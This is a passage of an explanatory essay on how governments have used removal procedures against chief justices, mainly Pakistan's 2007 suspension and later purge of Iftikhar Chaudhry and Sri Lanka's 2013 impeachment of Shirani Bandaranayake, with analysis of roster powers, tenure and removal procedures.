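# Removal of Chief Justices as a Weapon Against Judicial Independence

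## What a chief justice does and how one can be removed

A chief justice is the judge who presides over a country's highest court and, in many countries, over the judiciary as a whole. Because that court rules on what the government may lawfully do, most constitutions protect its judges from dismissal but allow their removal for serious misconduct. Some governments have used the removal procedure against chief justices whose rulings they disliked. In March 2007 Pakistan's military ruler, President Pervez Musharraf, suspended Chief Justice Iftikhar Muhammad Chaudhry and accused him of misconduct before a council of judges. In January 2013 Sri Lanka's parliament voted to impeach Chief Justice Shirani Bandaranayake, and President Mahinda Rajapaksa removed her from office. Both presidents claimed constitutional authority, but their critics saw retaliatory removal, which means removing a judge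 because of their rulings, whatever the stated ground.

### What the office controls

A government that wants different rulings has good reason to start by replacing the chief justice, because the office usually carries administrative powers that the other judges lack. The chief justice has only one vote among many. International Crisis Group's *Sri Lanka's Judiciary* (2009) describes a Supreme Court with a chief justice and six to ten other judges, so replacing one of them ought to have changed few results by vote alone.

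The most valuable of these is the power to choose which judges hear which case. Large supreme courts rarely sit all together, so someone has to pick the few judges who sit on each panel, or bench. In Pakistan that was long the chief justice, the "master of the roster". Reema Omer, a legal adviser to the International Commission of Jurists, wrote in Dawn's *Allocation of cases* (2021) that the chief justice decided when the court would hear a case and which judges would decide it, and that the court's own judgments called this his "sole prerogative". India's Supreme Court gave its chief justice the same title and power in a 1997 ruling, which Supreme Court Observer's *The "disproportionate" power of the Chief Justice of India* discusses.

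The power to choose panels can give a minority of a court's judges a majority in selected cases. Suppose five judges on a court of fifteen lean towards the government, and panels of three decide the cases. If the court draws its panels by lot, government-leaning judges will hold a majority on about 24 per cent of them. If a sympathetic chief justice picks the panels, those judges can hold a majority in every case the government cares about, without any judge changing their mind.

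Sri Lanka came close to this under Sarath Silva, chief justice from 1999 to 2009. By tradition, the court's most junior judge had assigned judges to cases at random. According to an account in the Colombo Telegraph, Silva gave the job to junior judges who were his close allies and kept two justices with independent views, Mark Fernando and C.V. Wigneswaran, off significant constitutional cases. Investigators from the International Bar Association heard similar complaints in 2009, but according to The Sunday Times of Colombo, they reported only that people believed senior judges were being sidelined.

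Chief justices differ in how much control they have over which judges hear a case, so a government gains more by removing one in some countries than in others. German courts adopt a yearly plan with criteria for matching cases to judges, detailed enough, Omer explains, to stop anyone from choosing a judge for a particular case. In Pakistan a committee now forms the benches, according to Dawn's *3 key judicial bodies reconstituted in light of 27th Constitutional Amendment*. The chief justice of the United States has no panel to pick, because the justices normally hear cases together, but chairs their weekly conference and, when in the majority, chooses who writes the court's opinion. Morrison and Stenhouse, in *The Chief Justice of the United States*, consider these powers more than ceremonial.

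Chief justices can also have power over other judges' careers. Sri Lanka's chief justice chairs the Judicial Service Commission, and under the constitution as it stood in 2013, the president appointed its other two members, both Supreme Court judges. *A Crisis of Legitimacy* (International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute, 2013) explains that the commission appoints lower-court judges and handles the promotion, transfer, discipline and dismissal of judges below the appeal courts. The International Crisis Group judged that Silva used these powers to punish judges who did not follow his wishes. Even a provincial magistrate whom the president never notices can lose a post through the chief justice. Pakistan's chief justice headed the council that tries complaints against all other senior judges.

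The last power, speaking for the judges, is harder to measure. Judges mostly cannot answer politicians in public, so the chief justice does it for them. The barrister Geoffrey Robertson's *Report on the Impeachment of Sri Lanka's Chief Justice* (2013), an inquiry for the Bar Human Rights Committee of England and Wales, called the holder "the representative of the judiciary as a whole". It considered removal "particularly problematic" for that reason and because of the office's role in disciplining other judges. When parliament impeached Bandaranayake, the International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ Condemns Impeachment Of Chief Justice* (2013) described the country's judiciary as "decapitated". That is a campaigner's word, but it fits a distinction that lawyers commonly draw between the independence of a judge and that of a court. The Centre for Policy Alternatives' *The Judiciary under the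 1978 Constitution* (2023) explains that a judge may have an independent mind and yet sit on a court that is not independent of the government. Capturing the chief justice's office can therefore weaken the court's independence without changing how individual judges think.

### Security of tenure and its exceptions

Security of tenure is the rule that a judge keeps office until a fixed age or term unless removed for proven cause. In 2007 and 2013, that age was 65 in both countries' Supreme Courts. The rule exists because a judge who could lose the job over a ruling has a personal stake in the outcome. Robertson treats tenure as fundamental to independence, which he defines as the state's duty to enable judges to follow conscience and the justice of the case, free from pressure.

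Protection from removal cannot be absolute, because a judge who takes bribes could then go on selling judgments until retirement. Chief justices can face serious allegations too. In 2006 Trinidad and Tobago convened a tribunal to hear an allegation that its chief justice, Sharma, had pressed the chief magistrate to acquit the leader of the opposition. Whether or not such a charge is true, a country needs a body that can hear it and act on its findings.

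Robertson would allow removal only for proven mental incapacity or for serious misconduct proved beyond reasonable doubt, preferably by a criminal conviction. International standards also require serious grounds and a fair hearing. The constitutions of Pakistan and Sri Lanka use the broader words "misconduct" and "misbehaviour", which can be stretched to cover lawful behaviour that a government dislikes. The International Crisis Group recounts that in 1984 a Sri Lankan parliamentary committee investigated Chief Justice Neville Samarakoon over a speech critical of government policy but declined to remove him.

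A government with enough votes or military force can also bypass the exception. Sri Lanka's 1978 constitution ended the service of all nineteen judges then on the country's top courts. The president did not reappoint seven of them, and nobody had to prove anything against those seven.

### Pakistan's Article 209: a council of judges

In Pakistan, judges conduct the inquiry. Article 209 of the constitution creates the Supreme Judicial Council, whose five members in 2007 were the Supreme Court's chief justice, its two next most senior judges, and the two High Court chief justices who had held that post longest.

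The accuser is typically the president, who sends the council a reference, a formal complaint asking it to inquire into a judge. The president need only form the opinion, on information from any source, that the judge may be incapable of doing the job or may have been guilty of misconduct. The council can also open an inquiry itself. It investigates with the Supreme Court's powers to summon witnesses and documents, and settles disagreements by majority. The president may remove the judge only if the council reports that the judge is incapable or guilty of misconduct and should be removed. Under Article 211, no court may question the council's proceedings or the removal.

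In the older text that the Supreme Court of Pakistan's *The Judicature* reproduces, the president also appoints the chief justice and names the most senior remaining judge as acting chief justice while the chief justice is suspended or absent. Tying the acting post to seniority limits the president's choice. It also creates an odd situation when the chief justice is the accused, because the acting chief justice heads the council that decides whether the chief justice can return to office. Chaudhry made this complaint in 2007. His petition to the Supreme Court cited the "prospects of advancement" of some council members, according to Shehzaad Nakhoda's chronology, *Presidential Reference against the Chief Justice of Pakistan and related proceedings* (2007). Article 209, as it stood that year, had no clause letting anyone suspend a judge while the council considered the case.

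Parliament has since rewritten the article. The *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 2024* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2024) added inefficiency as a ground for removal and gave the council six months to finish an inquiry the president orders. It also limited the chief justice to a three-year term and had a parliamentary committee choose each one from the three most senior judges. Previously, the post went to the most senior judge and politicians had no say (International Commission of Jurists, *Pakistan*, 2025).

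A year later the Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) enlarged the council to seven members to include judges of a new Federal Constitutional Court. It also made refusing a transfer a ground for removing a High Court judge. The chief justices of the two top courts jointly nominate one of the seven members. If they cannot agree, the president chooses between their candidates on the prime minister's advice. The president may now name any Supreme Court judge as that court's acting chief justice, regardless of seniority.

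### Sri Lanka's Article 107: parliament and the president

In Sri Lanka, politicians decide whether to remove a chief justice. Under Article 107 of the constitution, as in force in 2013 and reproduced in Constitute's *Sri Lanka 1978 (rev. 2010)*, at least one-third of the members of parliament (75 of 225) must sign a notice giving full particulars of the alleged misbehaviour or incapacity. Parliament can then pass an address, a formal request to the president, with the support of a majority of all its members (113), not just those present. The president makes the final order.

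The ground must be "proved misbehaviour or incapacity", but the article does not specify who must prove it. It leaves parliament to arrange the investigation and the judge's right to a hearing, either by law or by its own standing orders. In 2012, Standing Order 78A assigned the inquiry to a select committee of members. Robertson considers the article deficient here, and it is hard to disagree, because the requirement of proof is the judge's main protection and the people bringing the charge could write the rules for meeting it.

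The president also appointed the successor. From 2010 this required only asking for the observations of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition, the speaker and two other members of parliament. An acting chief justice had to come from the Supreme Court, but the president could choose any of its judges. (A body called the Constitutional Council must now approve a new chief justice.)

In the Westminster tradition from which the address comes, the head of state is a figurehead who signs what parliament sends. Sri Lanka's president in 2013, by contrast, led the governing coalition, which had won 144 seats in 2010. The same political group could therefore make the accusations, hold the majority on the committee, carry the vote, issue the removal order and choose the new chief justice. Removing the judge who presided over the constitution's interpretation took only 113 votes, fewer than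 the 150, or two-thirds of parliament, needed to amend it.

The parliamentary route still has some merit. Robertson calls the address archaic but defends its basic idea because it makes judges answer to an elected body outside their own profession, which matters if judges tend to protect one another. Pakistan's council is open to the objection that judges may protect a colleague, and also to the opposite objection that they may be the colleague's rivals.

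### A working test for retaliatory removal

Robertson judged the Sri Lankan case by the reason for the impeachment, the nature of the charges, the fairness of the hearing and the political pressure on parliament. The reason is the difficult one to establish, because governments seldom say they are punishing a judge for a ruling. Outsiders have to infer it, and the most useful evidence is usually the timing of the removal relative to the judge's rulings, the choice of judges, the speed of the removal, and who gains from it.

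Timing is the easiest to check. On 31 October 2012, a panel under Bandaranayake ruled for a second time against a bill the government badly wanted. Members of the governing coalition began the motion to remove her the next day. The one-day gap is striking, but its weight as evidence depends on how often the judge rules against the government. If a court does so every week, any removal will closely follow an adverse ruling.

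Removing a chief justice involves choosing both the judges who investigate and the judge who takes over. When Musharraf acted on 9 March 2007, the most senior judge after Chaudhry, Rana Bhagwandas, was abroad on leave, so Javed Iqbal became acting chief justice and therefore chair of the council. This looks suspicious, but less so given that Iqbal was the most senior judge available and that Bhagwandas took over as acting chief justice when he returned two weeks later.

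Speed also needs careful interpretation. According to Nakhoda's chronology, the reference against Chaudhry, the order restraining him from acting, Iqbal's appointment and the formation of the council all happened on that one day in March. There can be an honest reason to take a judge off the bench quickly if there is evidence that he is selling judgments. There is much less reason to rush the finding of guilt, and haste at that stage suggests that someone needed the result by a certain date.

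One can judge who gains from a removal by the cases pending before the court, who appoints the replacement, and how the replacement then rules. A successor's earlier career is a poor guide by itself. Bandaranayake's successor, Mohan Peiris, had been the government's attorney general. Robertson, though open to other criticism of Peiris, observes that lawyers who once acted for governments sometimes become remarkably independent judges.

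The test has a serious weakness, because a judge the government finds inconvenient may also be guilty. A government might hold evidence of bribery for years and produce it the week after a ruling it dislikes. All the signs would then correctly indicate retaliation, even though the judge had taken the money. The signs help explain why the government acted, but it takes a fair hearing to determine whether the charges are true.

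Robertson accepts impeachment only when it is fair and nobody can credibly suggest that it is a reprisal. Read strictly, the second condition would protect a corrupt judge who had once ruled against the government, because any later charge would look like revenge. It seems better to let an independent tribunal convict on good evidence whatever the government's motive, but to require stronger proof and investigators the government did not choose when there are signs of retaliation.

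Sri Lanka had neither kind of protection before 2012. The International Crisis Group concluded in 2009 that politicians threatened impeachment only on thinly veiled political grounds, against judges who had broken with the ruling coalition, and that the country had no effective way to discipline corrupt or abusive judges. An attempt to impeach Silva failed around 2001, and he stayed in office for another eight years.

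## Pakistan, March to July 2007: a suspension the Supreme Court overturned

### The rulings that worried Musharraf

Iftikhar Chaudhry became chief justice of Pakistan in June 2005. Within two years his court had given President Musharraf, a general who had seized power in 1999 and still commanded the army, several reasons to want him replaced. Chaudhry often used the court's suo motu power to open cases on its own initiative, and he summoned officials to answer for alleged abuses. Dawn reported that in his later petition against his suspension, Chaudhry said the president and prime minister were displeased with him because of the 6,000 human rights cases he had taken up.

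In 2006 the court hurt the government's economic programme by stopping the sale of Pakistan Steel Mills, a state monopoly, to private investors. The judges accepted that privatisation policy was ordinarily the executive's business. But they found that officials had broken mandatory rules, which affected the vetting of one of the buyers and the valuation of the mills. They also found that the final terms differed from those advertised. The Law Library of Congress's *Suspension and Reinstatement of the Chief Justice of Pakistan*, which quotes the ruling, lists it among the major decisions against the government. Prime Minister Shaukat Aziz, whose government had arranged the sale, later advised Musharraf to file the complaint against Chaudhry.

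In the missing persons cases, families accused the military and its main intelligence agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), of secretly imprisoning hundreds of people during the "war on terror", many of them from Chaudhry's home province of Balochistan. Chaudhry told the attorney general to investigate, and some of the missing came home. By early 2007 the court was demanding that the government account for the rest.

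Musharraf's opponents thought the real reason for the suspension was a case that the court had yet to decide. A 2004 law allowed him to be both president and army chief until 2007, and he wanted another term as president while remaining army chief. According to the Law Library, in February 2007, the month before the suspension, Chaudhry told trainee military officers he thought Musharraf could not stay on as army chief if he ran again.

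That timing is suggestive, but less so because Chaudhry's court ruled against the government so often. The court also ruled against parties outside Musharraf's side, striking down parts of a bill from the North-West Frontier provincial assembly that would have created a religious ombudsman to police morals. The two-offices question is still the most persuasive motive, because it had a deadline and a ruling against Musharraf could have forced him to give up one of his posts. This is an inference, since nobody has produced a document in which the government gave it as the reason.

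### The legal steps of 9 March

On 9 March Chaudhry heard cases until about 10.30 a.m. and then drove to Army House in Rawalpindi to see President Musharraf. His sworn account, The News' *Text of chief justice's affidavit* (2007), describes Musharraf, in uniform, reading out allegations from small pieces of paper in front of the prime minister and the heads of three intelligence agencies. Musharraf pressed him to resign, offered to "accommodate" him if he did, and warned him of a formal complaint if he did not. Chaudhry refused. He swore that officers then kept him in the room until after five o'clock and turned his car back when he tried to drive to the Supreme Court.

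The government disputed this. Musharraf's chief of staff, Hamid Javaid, swore in an affidavit printed by Business Recorder that Chaudhry had asked for the meeting. The head of the Intelligence Bureau denied that the president had lost his temper, and the head of military intelligence said that officers were in no position to make demands of a chief justice. Both sides agreed that Musharraf had used notes to go through a list of allegations. The legality of what followed did not depend on which account was true, because the government had put the important steps in writing.

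Musharraf signed a reference to the Supreme Judicial Council. He also issued a notification restraining Chaudhry from acting as chief justice or as a judge, on the ground that the reference left him "unable to perform the functions of his office". The notification cited no law allowing a president to restrain a judge. A second notification appointed Javed Iqbal acting chief justice, under the article of the constitution that permits this when the chief justice is absent or unable to do the job. The council met after six that evening, with Iqbal as chair, and issued its own order restraining Chaudhry.

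Each step depended on the one before, and nothing supported the first. Chaudhry was unable to do his job only because the president had forbidden him to do it. That supposed inability created the vacancy for an acting chief justice, who then presided over the council that confirmed the ban. If the president had no power to restrain a judge, the later steps were unlawful too.

The government justified the restraint near the end of the reference, published in Dawn's *Text of reference against CJ* (2007). Aziz had advised that the president could act under his "constitutional and inherent powers", that it would be improper for a judge to keep sitting while the council considered a complaint, and that this followed past practice. The reference gives no example of the practice, and the Law Library reports that no government had previously made a chief justice "non-functional", the term officials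 and newspapers used. Under the same passage, the most senior of the other judges was to act in Chaudhry's place. That judge, Rana Bhagwandas, was abroad, so the second notification gave the post to the most senior judge "available".

Waiting for Bhagwandas would have taken about two weeks. Chaudhry told the council that there was no urgent need to meet without him, and the government never explained what harm waiting would have done. Chaudhry also swore that the council's secretary had not called the evening meeting and that special flights had brought two of its members to Islamabad from Lahore and Karachi. The Supreme Court later criticised the council on similar grounds, including its haste and its failure to explain why it met at that hour.

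### Forced leave, backdated

Lawyers noticed almost at once that the suspension had no legal basis. Malik Mohammed Qayyum, a former president of the Supreme Court Bar Association who later argued the government's case, told reporters that neither the constitution nor any statute allowed anyone to suspend the chief justice. But Dawn reported that he also pointed to a 1970 presidential order that let the president send a judge on forced leave once a reference was pending.

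On 15 March, in an order published in the Gazette of Pakistan (2007), Musharraf placed Chaudhry on compulsory leave "with effect from the 9th March" until the council had reported and the president had decided what to do. He relied on the Judges (Compulsory Leave) Order, which a military government had issued three years before the constitution and parliament had validated in 1975. Nakhoda thought the 15 March order was meant to give legal cover to the earlier decree.

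Besides citing a law, the new order gave the government a basis for appointing an acting chief justice, because a judge on leave is absent and absence is one of the situations in which the constitution allows such an appointment. But by backdating the leave six days, the government came close to admitting that the original restraint was not legally valid by itself. Dawn reported that Iftikhar Hussain Gilani, a former law minister, alleged that someone had tampered with the first notification. The gazette contains two separate orders, which looks more like a second attempt to justify the restraint than a forgery.

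If the 1970 decree was valid, a president could, without having to prove anything, take any senior judge off the bench by filing a complaint and keep the judge off until the council finished considering it. Security of tenure would then have protected a judge's title and salary but not the power to decide cases, which was what a government would care about.

### The charges and Chaudhry's answer

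Eleven of the reference's seventeen pages were about Chaudhry's son, Arsalan, according to Dawn's *Reference focuses on CJ's son* (2007). Musharraf accused Chaudhry of using his position to get Arsalan, a doctor, into a series of public jobs for which he was not qualified.

The accusation included dates and file references. Arsalan entered a medical college in 1996 on a provincial chief minister's nomination, with 639 marks when admission on merit required 750. In June 2005 he became a medical officer in Balochistan. Less than four weeks later the chief minister ordered his transfer to an administrative post, although the department had no suitable vacancy. By the end of September he was an assistant director at the Federal Investigation Agency, and the following spring officials promoted him and backdated the promotion. According to the reference, he had also failed the competitive civil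 service examination three times.

The rules did not allow Arsalan to join the police service permanently. According to the reference, Chaudhry summoned the civil servant in charge of appointments to his home at nine in the evening on 31 May 2006 and insisted that the rules be changed so that Arsalan could. In June that official sent the prime minister a draft amendment "tailor made" for Arsalan. Chaudhry then allegedly pressed the prime minister's office almost daily to approve it.

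If true, this was serious misconduct, since a chief justice who asks ministers for favours is badly placed to rule on their cases. But it was a strange charge for this government to bring, because its own officials had granted every favour and the prime minister's office had known about the police scheme since May 2006. The government waited about nine months after the draft amendment before it treated any of this as a reason to remove the judge. The charge could still be true, but the delay suggests that the government had some other reason for acting when it did.

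The remaining charges varied in seriousness. Chaudhry was entitled to one car with a 1600cc engine, but the reference lists seven cars at his disposal in Islamabad, including a 3000cc Mercedes. He allegedly demanded police escorts, official aircraft and senior bureaucrats to greet him at airports. A more worrying charge was that he had announced decisions in open court and then issued written orders that differed from them, in one case with perhaps 55 million rupees at stake. He was also accused of accepting accommodation with a litigant, but the text Dawn published, which has one paragraph marked as deleted, gives no supporting facts.

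The president's chief of staff made further allegations in his affidavit, including false petrol receipts, some from a filling station that sold only diesel. He also alleged that Chaudhry had ordered two High Court judges to stay away from court until they retired. If he did, Chaudhry had treated them much as Musharraf was now treating him. Outside the government, a former president of the Balochistan Bar Association also complained that Chaudhry had behaved autocratically as chief justice of that province.

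Chaudhry denied all the allegations. By his own account, when the Mercedes was raised at Army House, he said that Prime Minister Aziz, who was present, had sent him the car, and Aziz did not reply. Chaudhry later asked for a public trial before an impartial body, with access to the records he needed for his defence. The council met in private and had sent him the reference without the supporting documents. For the first four days, he had to prepare his answer while police confined him and his family to a house with no working telephone.

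### Three judges with something at stake

Chaudhry objected to three of the council's five members, accusing them of bias. Those three formed a majority and could have recommended his removal.

Dawn set out his reasons in April. If Chaudhry was removed, Javed Iqbal could expect to be chief justice for three and a half years after Bhagwandas retired. Abdul Hameed Dogar reportedly faced a complaint of his own before the council, over alleged misappropriation at a university. The third, Iftikhar Hussain Chaudhry, chief justice of the Lahore High Court, allegedly faced more than one complaint. The suspended chief justice had also rejected his recommendations for new judges and opposed his promotion to the Supreme Court in 2005, and the two men were not on speaking terms. The Lahore judge's brother, a government minister, was defending the reference on television.

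Iqbal's conflict is the most troubling for the council's design because it did not depend on his character. A council of the most senior judges will usually include someone who moves up when the chief justice is removed. The case against Dogar is weaker, since an unresolved complaint shows dependence but not hostility. Whoever controlled the council could decide the outcome of the complaint, and the government had just shown that it could change who that was.

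The Lahore chief justice had the clearest personal grudge, though Chaudhry had arguably helped to create it by blocking colleagues' promotions. A chief justice should not be able to escape inquiry by pointing to enemies he made this way, but the usual answer is to replace the member concerned. Article 209 already provided for the next judge in seniority to step in when a member could not act. Sources told Dawn that Sabihuddin Ahmed of the Sindh High Court, one of the two members Chaudhry had not challenged, had himself asked to be excused.

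The council continued with the same five members. On 18 April it rejected the defence's request for a decision on the bias objections, and that day Chaudhry took the dispute to his own court, the Supreme Court.

### From the council to the court

Chaudhry was the first serving chief justice of Pakistan to petition the Supreme Court in his own defence. His lawyers used Article 184(3), which lets the court hear matters of public importance about fundamental rights without an earlier case in a lower court. Their petition raised 132 questions. Dawn reported that his lead counsel, Aitzaz Ahsan, told a press conference they had filed it because "we don't trust the Supreme Judicial Council".

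The petition faced two obstacles. The first was Article 211, which shielded the council from the courts, and the government argued at first that the council was the only proper forum. The second was finding judges to hear the case, because whoever was acting chief justice would pick the bench, and the petition challenged the acting chief justice's right to hold the post.

The first bench had three judges, and its head, Sardar Mohammad Raza Khan, was also a member of the council. He withdrew on 24 April because he had signed the council's order against Chaudhry. Bhagwandas, who had taken over from Iqbal as acting chief justice a month earlier, then chose five judges under M. Javed Buttar. The government complained that these five were too junior and asked for a full court, meaning all the judges, as Chaudhry already had.

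On 7 May the five judges stayed the council's proceedings and asked for a full court. They barred Bhagwandas and the three Supreme Court judges on the council from sitting on the full court. The next day Bhagwandas named fourteen judges, led by Khalilur Rehman Ramday. They assembled on 14 May, two days after dozens of people had died in Karachi in violence over the case. Falak Sher then stepped down, leaving thirteen judges. He considered himself the most senior judge in the country, ahead of Chaudhry, and thought it improper to judge a junior colleague's case.

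This process dealt with the roster problem fairly well. Bhagwandas had an interest in the case, since a ruling for Chaudhry would end his own time as acting chief justice, but the request that every eligible judge sit left him almost no choice over the bench. Its thirteen members were the eleven permanent judges who had declared no conflict and two temporary judges, so neither side could plausibly say that the other had picked them.

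During the hearings in June, Ramday asked what security a judge had if a "two liner notification" could send the judge home. According to Dawn, he also wondered what a court should do when there was a genuine case against a judge and the inquiry dragged on for months.

The government then damaged its own position. On 2 July the bench found material among the government's papers that Ramday called "vexatious and scandalous". Chaudhry's counsel said it included photographs taken inside the chief justice's home. The judges banned intelligence officers from the court and ordered a search of the building and their own homes for listening devices. The government apologised unconditionally, and one of its lawyers soon told the court it would drop one of the charges.

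### The order of 20 July

The court announced its decision in a short order, with reasons to follow. The table lists its rulings as printed in Dawn's *Supreme Court short order* (2007).

| Question | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Could the court hear the petition? | Yes | 13–0 |
| Was the reference valid? | No, set aside | 10–3 |
| Were the 1970 decree and the forced leave valid? | No, the decree was unconstitutional | 13–0 |
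| Were the restraining orders of the president and the council valid? | No, both illegal | 13–0 |
| Were the acting chief justices validly appointed? | No, but their ordinary work stood | 13–0 |
| Was the chief justice accountable? | No ruling needed, as nobody had denied it | – |

Chaudhry returned to office, and the court treated him as having held it throughout. The unanimous rulings matter more for other judges than the divided one, because they removed the power of both the president and the council to suspend a judge. A government could still accuse a judge, but the judge would keep hearing cases while the accusation was pending.

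The three dissenters, Faqir Muhammad Khokhar, Buttar and Saiyed Saeed Ashhad, agreed with all of that. They disagreed with the other ten only about the reference, which they thought the president had the authority to file. They therefore concluded that the Supreme Court could itself restrain Chaudhry, using its power over fundamental rights together with its general power to do complete justice. Buttar had led the bench that stopped the council's inquiry in May, so the three were not simply voting with the government.

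Their position would have kept the charges pending and let judges, rather than the accuser, decide on suspension. It also offers an answer to Ramday's question about the judge who really is corrupt. But a court can misuse suspension too, especially when one person chooses the bench. In September 2025 Justice Tariq Mehmood Jahangiri cited the Chaudhry judgment against a court order that barred him from sitting while a challenge to his law degree was pending, according to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025).

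Ten of the thirteen judges set aside this particular reference, which is narrower than denying the president's authority to file one. The law professor Ali Khan (2007), in *Pakistan's Supreme Court shows the way*, called the decision bold and reported that the other three had upheld that authority. Mohammad Nawaz Abbasi, one of the ten, later cautioned that courts should not ordinarily review a reference that a president had competently filed. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah relied on that passage in a 2020 opinion on another Supreme Court judge's case.

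According to Shah, the Chaudhry judgment held that the ban on questioning the council does not protect a body that acts outside its powers, in bad faith or with the wrong membership. Shah adds that the ban does not cover what officials do before a complaint reaches the council, so courts can review how a government gathered its evidence and decided to accuse a judge.

The ruling on the acting chief justices could have seriously disrupted the courts. If neither Iqbal nor Bhagwandas had lawfully held the post, every bench they had formed since 9 March was open to challenge, including the one deciding this case. The court avoided that with the de facto doctrine, which upholds the official acts of someone who appeared to hold an office even if the appointment turns out to be void. The doctrine protects people who had no reason to doubt the official's authority, such as litigants whose appeals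 came before the court that spring. The judges did not extend it to the council's order against Chaudhry, which they struck down.

Former chief justice Saeed-uz-Zaman Siddiqui told Dawn that the judges had made up their own minds, but that the public campaign for Chaudhry had perhaps helped them think independently. If so, the same legal arguments might have failed without the campaign.

### The reasons, 29 months late

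The detailed judgment, 199 pages long, came out in December 2009. In it, Ramday held that the constitution gives nobody the power to suspend a senior judge, and that a president has only the powers it specifically confers, so the president could not rely on the "inherent powers" claimed in the reference. The office of chief justice had never been vacant, so no acting chief justice could be appointed. JURIST's *Pakistan high court releases judgment on reinstatement of ousted chief justice* quotes a passage that also calls both the council's composition under Iqbal and its proceedings until 15 March unconstitutional.

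Ramday then addressed motive, which the short order had not. He found that the restraint served a "collateral purpose", the "elimination of the petitioner from the judicial scene". Dawn reported that he also held that the method of removal was clearly in bad faith and that the council's evening meeting was not a good-faith use of its powers. This comes very close to a finding of retaliatory removal, though in the quoted passages he does not name the ruling that Musharraf feared.

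The published finding of bad faith should be read with some caution. The judges explained their ruling in December 2009, when Musharraf had left office and Chaudhry, who had won the case, was leading the court again after a second removal and return. Their votes and main legal conclusions need less caution because they date from July 2007, when the judges had much more to lose by ruling against a sitting military president.

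### The charges nobody tried

No court or council decided whether Chaudhry had pressed officials to promote his son, or whether his written orders had contradicted what he said in court. The Supreme Court dealt with the subject in two sentences of its short order, saying that nobody had argued that a chief justice was unaccountable.

That was only a partial answer. Chaudhry had asked the court to declare that the council could not inquire into a chief justice at all, though he had not claimed to be above the law. Another petition argued that only the full Supreme Court could try a chief justice. In its short order, the court did not say which body should hear a charge against a chief justice, nor did it send Chaudhry's case to a council without the three contested members.

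There is a reasonable defence of the ten judges. If a president files a complaint to get rid of a judge, letting the inquiry continue gives him part of what he wanted, and here it would have left Chaudhry under accusation through an election year. The material the government filed in July had also shown that the judges could not trust it to present evidence honestly. But the allegations about Arsalan rested largely on dated official letters, which an independent investigator could have checked whatever Musharraf's motives. The council had the power to open its own inquiry, though it would have had to investigate a chief justice who had just returned in triumph. Musharraf said publicly that he accepted the ruling.

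## Pakistan, 2007 to 2009: removal by oath and the lawyers' campaign for reinstatement

Musharraf accepted the ruling for fifteen weeks. On 3 November 2007, acting as army chief, he declared an emergency, suspended the constitution and required judges to swear a new oath. Chaudhry and about sixty other judges lost their posts. After Musharraf resigned, an elected government continued to keep some of them out, and the last did not return until March 2009.

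### An election result nobody could publish

After July, the Supreme Court turned to whether Musharraf could run for another term as president while commanding the army. In *The Lawyers' Movement in Pakistan*, Maryam Khan (2023) uses interviews with 23 of the lawyers who led the campaign for Chaudhry to reconstruct what followed. The court first rejected petitions against Musharraf holding both offices. The lawyers then put up their own presidential candidate, the retired judge Wajihuddin Ahmad, who challenged Musharraf's eligibility. Days before the 6 October vote, the judges agreed to hear the challenge. They let the vote go ahead but barred the Election Commission from announcing the result until they had ruled.

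Maryam Khan suspects that the judges were delaying because they feared retaliation. Eleven of them were still hearing Wajihuddin's petition when Musharraf declared the emergency, and nobody can say how they would have ruled. Chaudhry's restored court later condemned the emergency in an order that Dawn printed as *Text of Supreme Court judgment* (2009). Even in that order, the judges wrote only that Musharraf was "perhaps" not expecting a favourable decision.

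Musharraf's motive is even easier to infer than it was in March, because he removed only judges, and it is hard to think of a national emergency that would require that. After his coup in 1999 he had suspended the national and provincial assemblies and dismissed the government. In 2007 he left them all in place.

### How an oath removes a judge

Unlike the March suspension, the November removals needed no reference and no council. Musharraf issued a Provisional Constitutional Order, a military ruler's decree that displaces the constitution, and a second decree prescribing an oath for judges. Judges kept their office only if they swore the oath, and the government did not invite all of them to do so.

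The invitations let the government choose its judges individually without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. The oath also compromised the judges who remained, because a judge who has just sworn to serve under a decree cannot easily strike it down.

Removal by oath had worked before. The judges wrote in 2009 that the military ruler Zia-ul-Haq had removed some judges and rewarded compliant ones, and that Musharraf had done the same in 2000, when he dismissed many who refused to cooperate. Chaudhry took the 2000 oath, as did Ramday, who later wrote the judgment reinstating Chaudhry. According to Maryam Khan, Chaudhry then sided with the government in every important political case until he became chief justice. In July 2008, while deposed, he admitted in an interview for Berkman's *The Pakistani Lawyers' Movement and the Popular Currency of Judicial Power* (2010) that taking the oath "was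 wrong".

### The judges who refused

On the day of the emergency, seven judges led by Chaudhry issued their own order in the case on Wajihuddin's petition. They barred the president and prime minister from taking any step against the independence of the judiciary, and told every judge of the Supreme Court and the High Courts not to take the oath. Court registrars faxed the order to the judges that day.

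The order did not stop Musharraf, but it meant that judges who took the oath in November 2007 were disobeying the Supreme Court as well as making the political choice that judges had made in 2000. That disobedience would matter two years later.

The restored court counted the judges who lost office as follows.

| Court | Judges in office | Lost office |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 18 | 13 |
| Lahore High Court | 31 | 18 |
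| Sindh High Court | 28 | 24 |
| Peshawar High Court | 13 | 6 |
| Balochistan High Court | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 61 |

Other counts differ slightly. Maryam Khan gives 64 out of 95. The political scientist Yasser Kureshi reports in *When Judges Defy Dictators* (2021) that 63 per cent refused, and calls this defiance unprecedented and the purge the largest in Pakistan's history. The court's figure of 61 includes judges who were never invited to take the oath, so the share who actively refused was probably somewhat lower, though still far more than enough to cause a scandal for Musharraf. The judges seemed especially pained by Balochistan, where all five judges took the oath.

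The government confined the deposed judges to their homes, took television news stations off the air, banned public gatherings and arrested thousands of lawyers and activists. Berkman reports that Muneer Malik, who had led the Supreme Court Bar Association that spring, almost died in jail because his jailers denied him medical attention. A lawyer quoted in *Seeking Supremacy* (Kureshi 2022) remembered police breaking into the High Court's premises and taking him and his colleagues the next morning to an anti-terrorism court, from which they went to prison.

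### What the Dogar court gave the government

Abdul Hameed Dogar, whom Chaudhry had accused of bias in the spring, took the oath along with four other Supreme Court judges, and Musharraf made him chief justice. New appointments filled out the bench.

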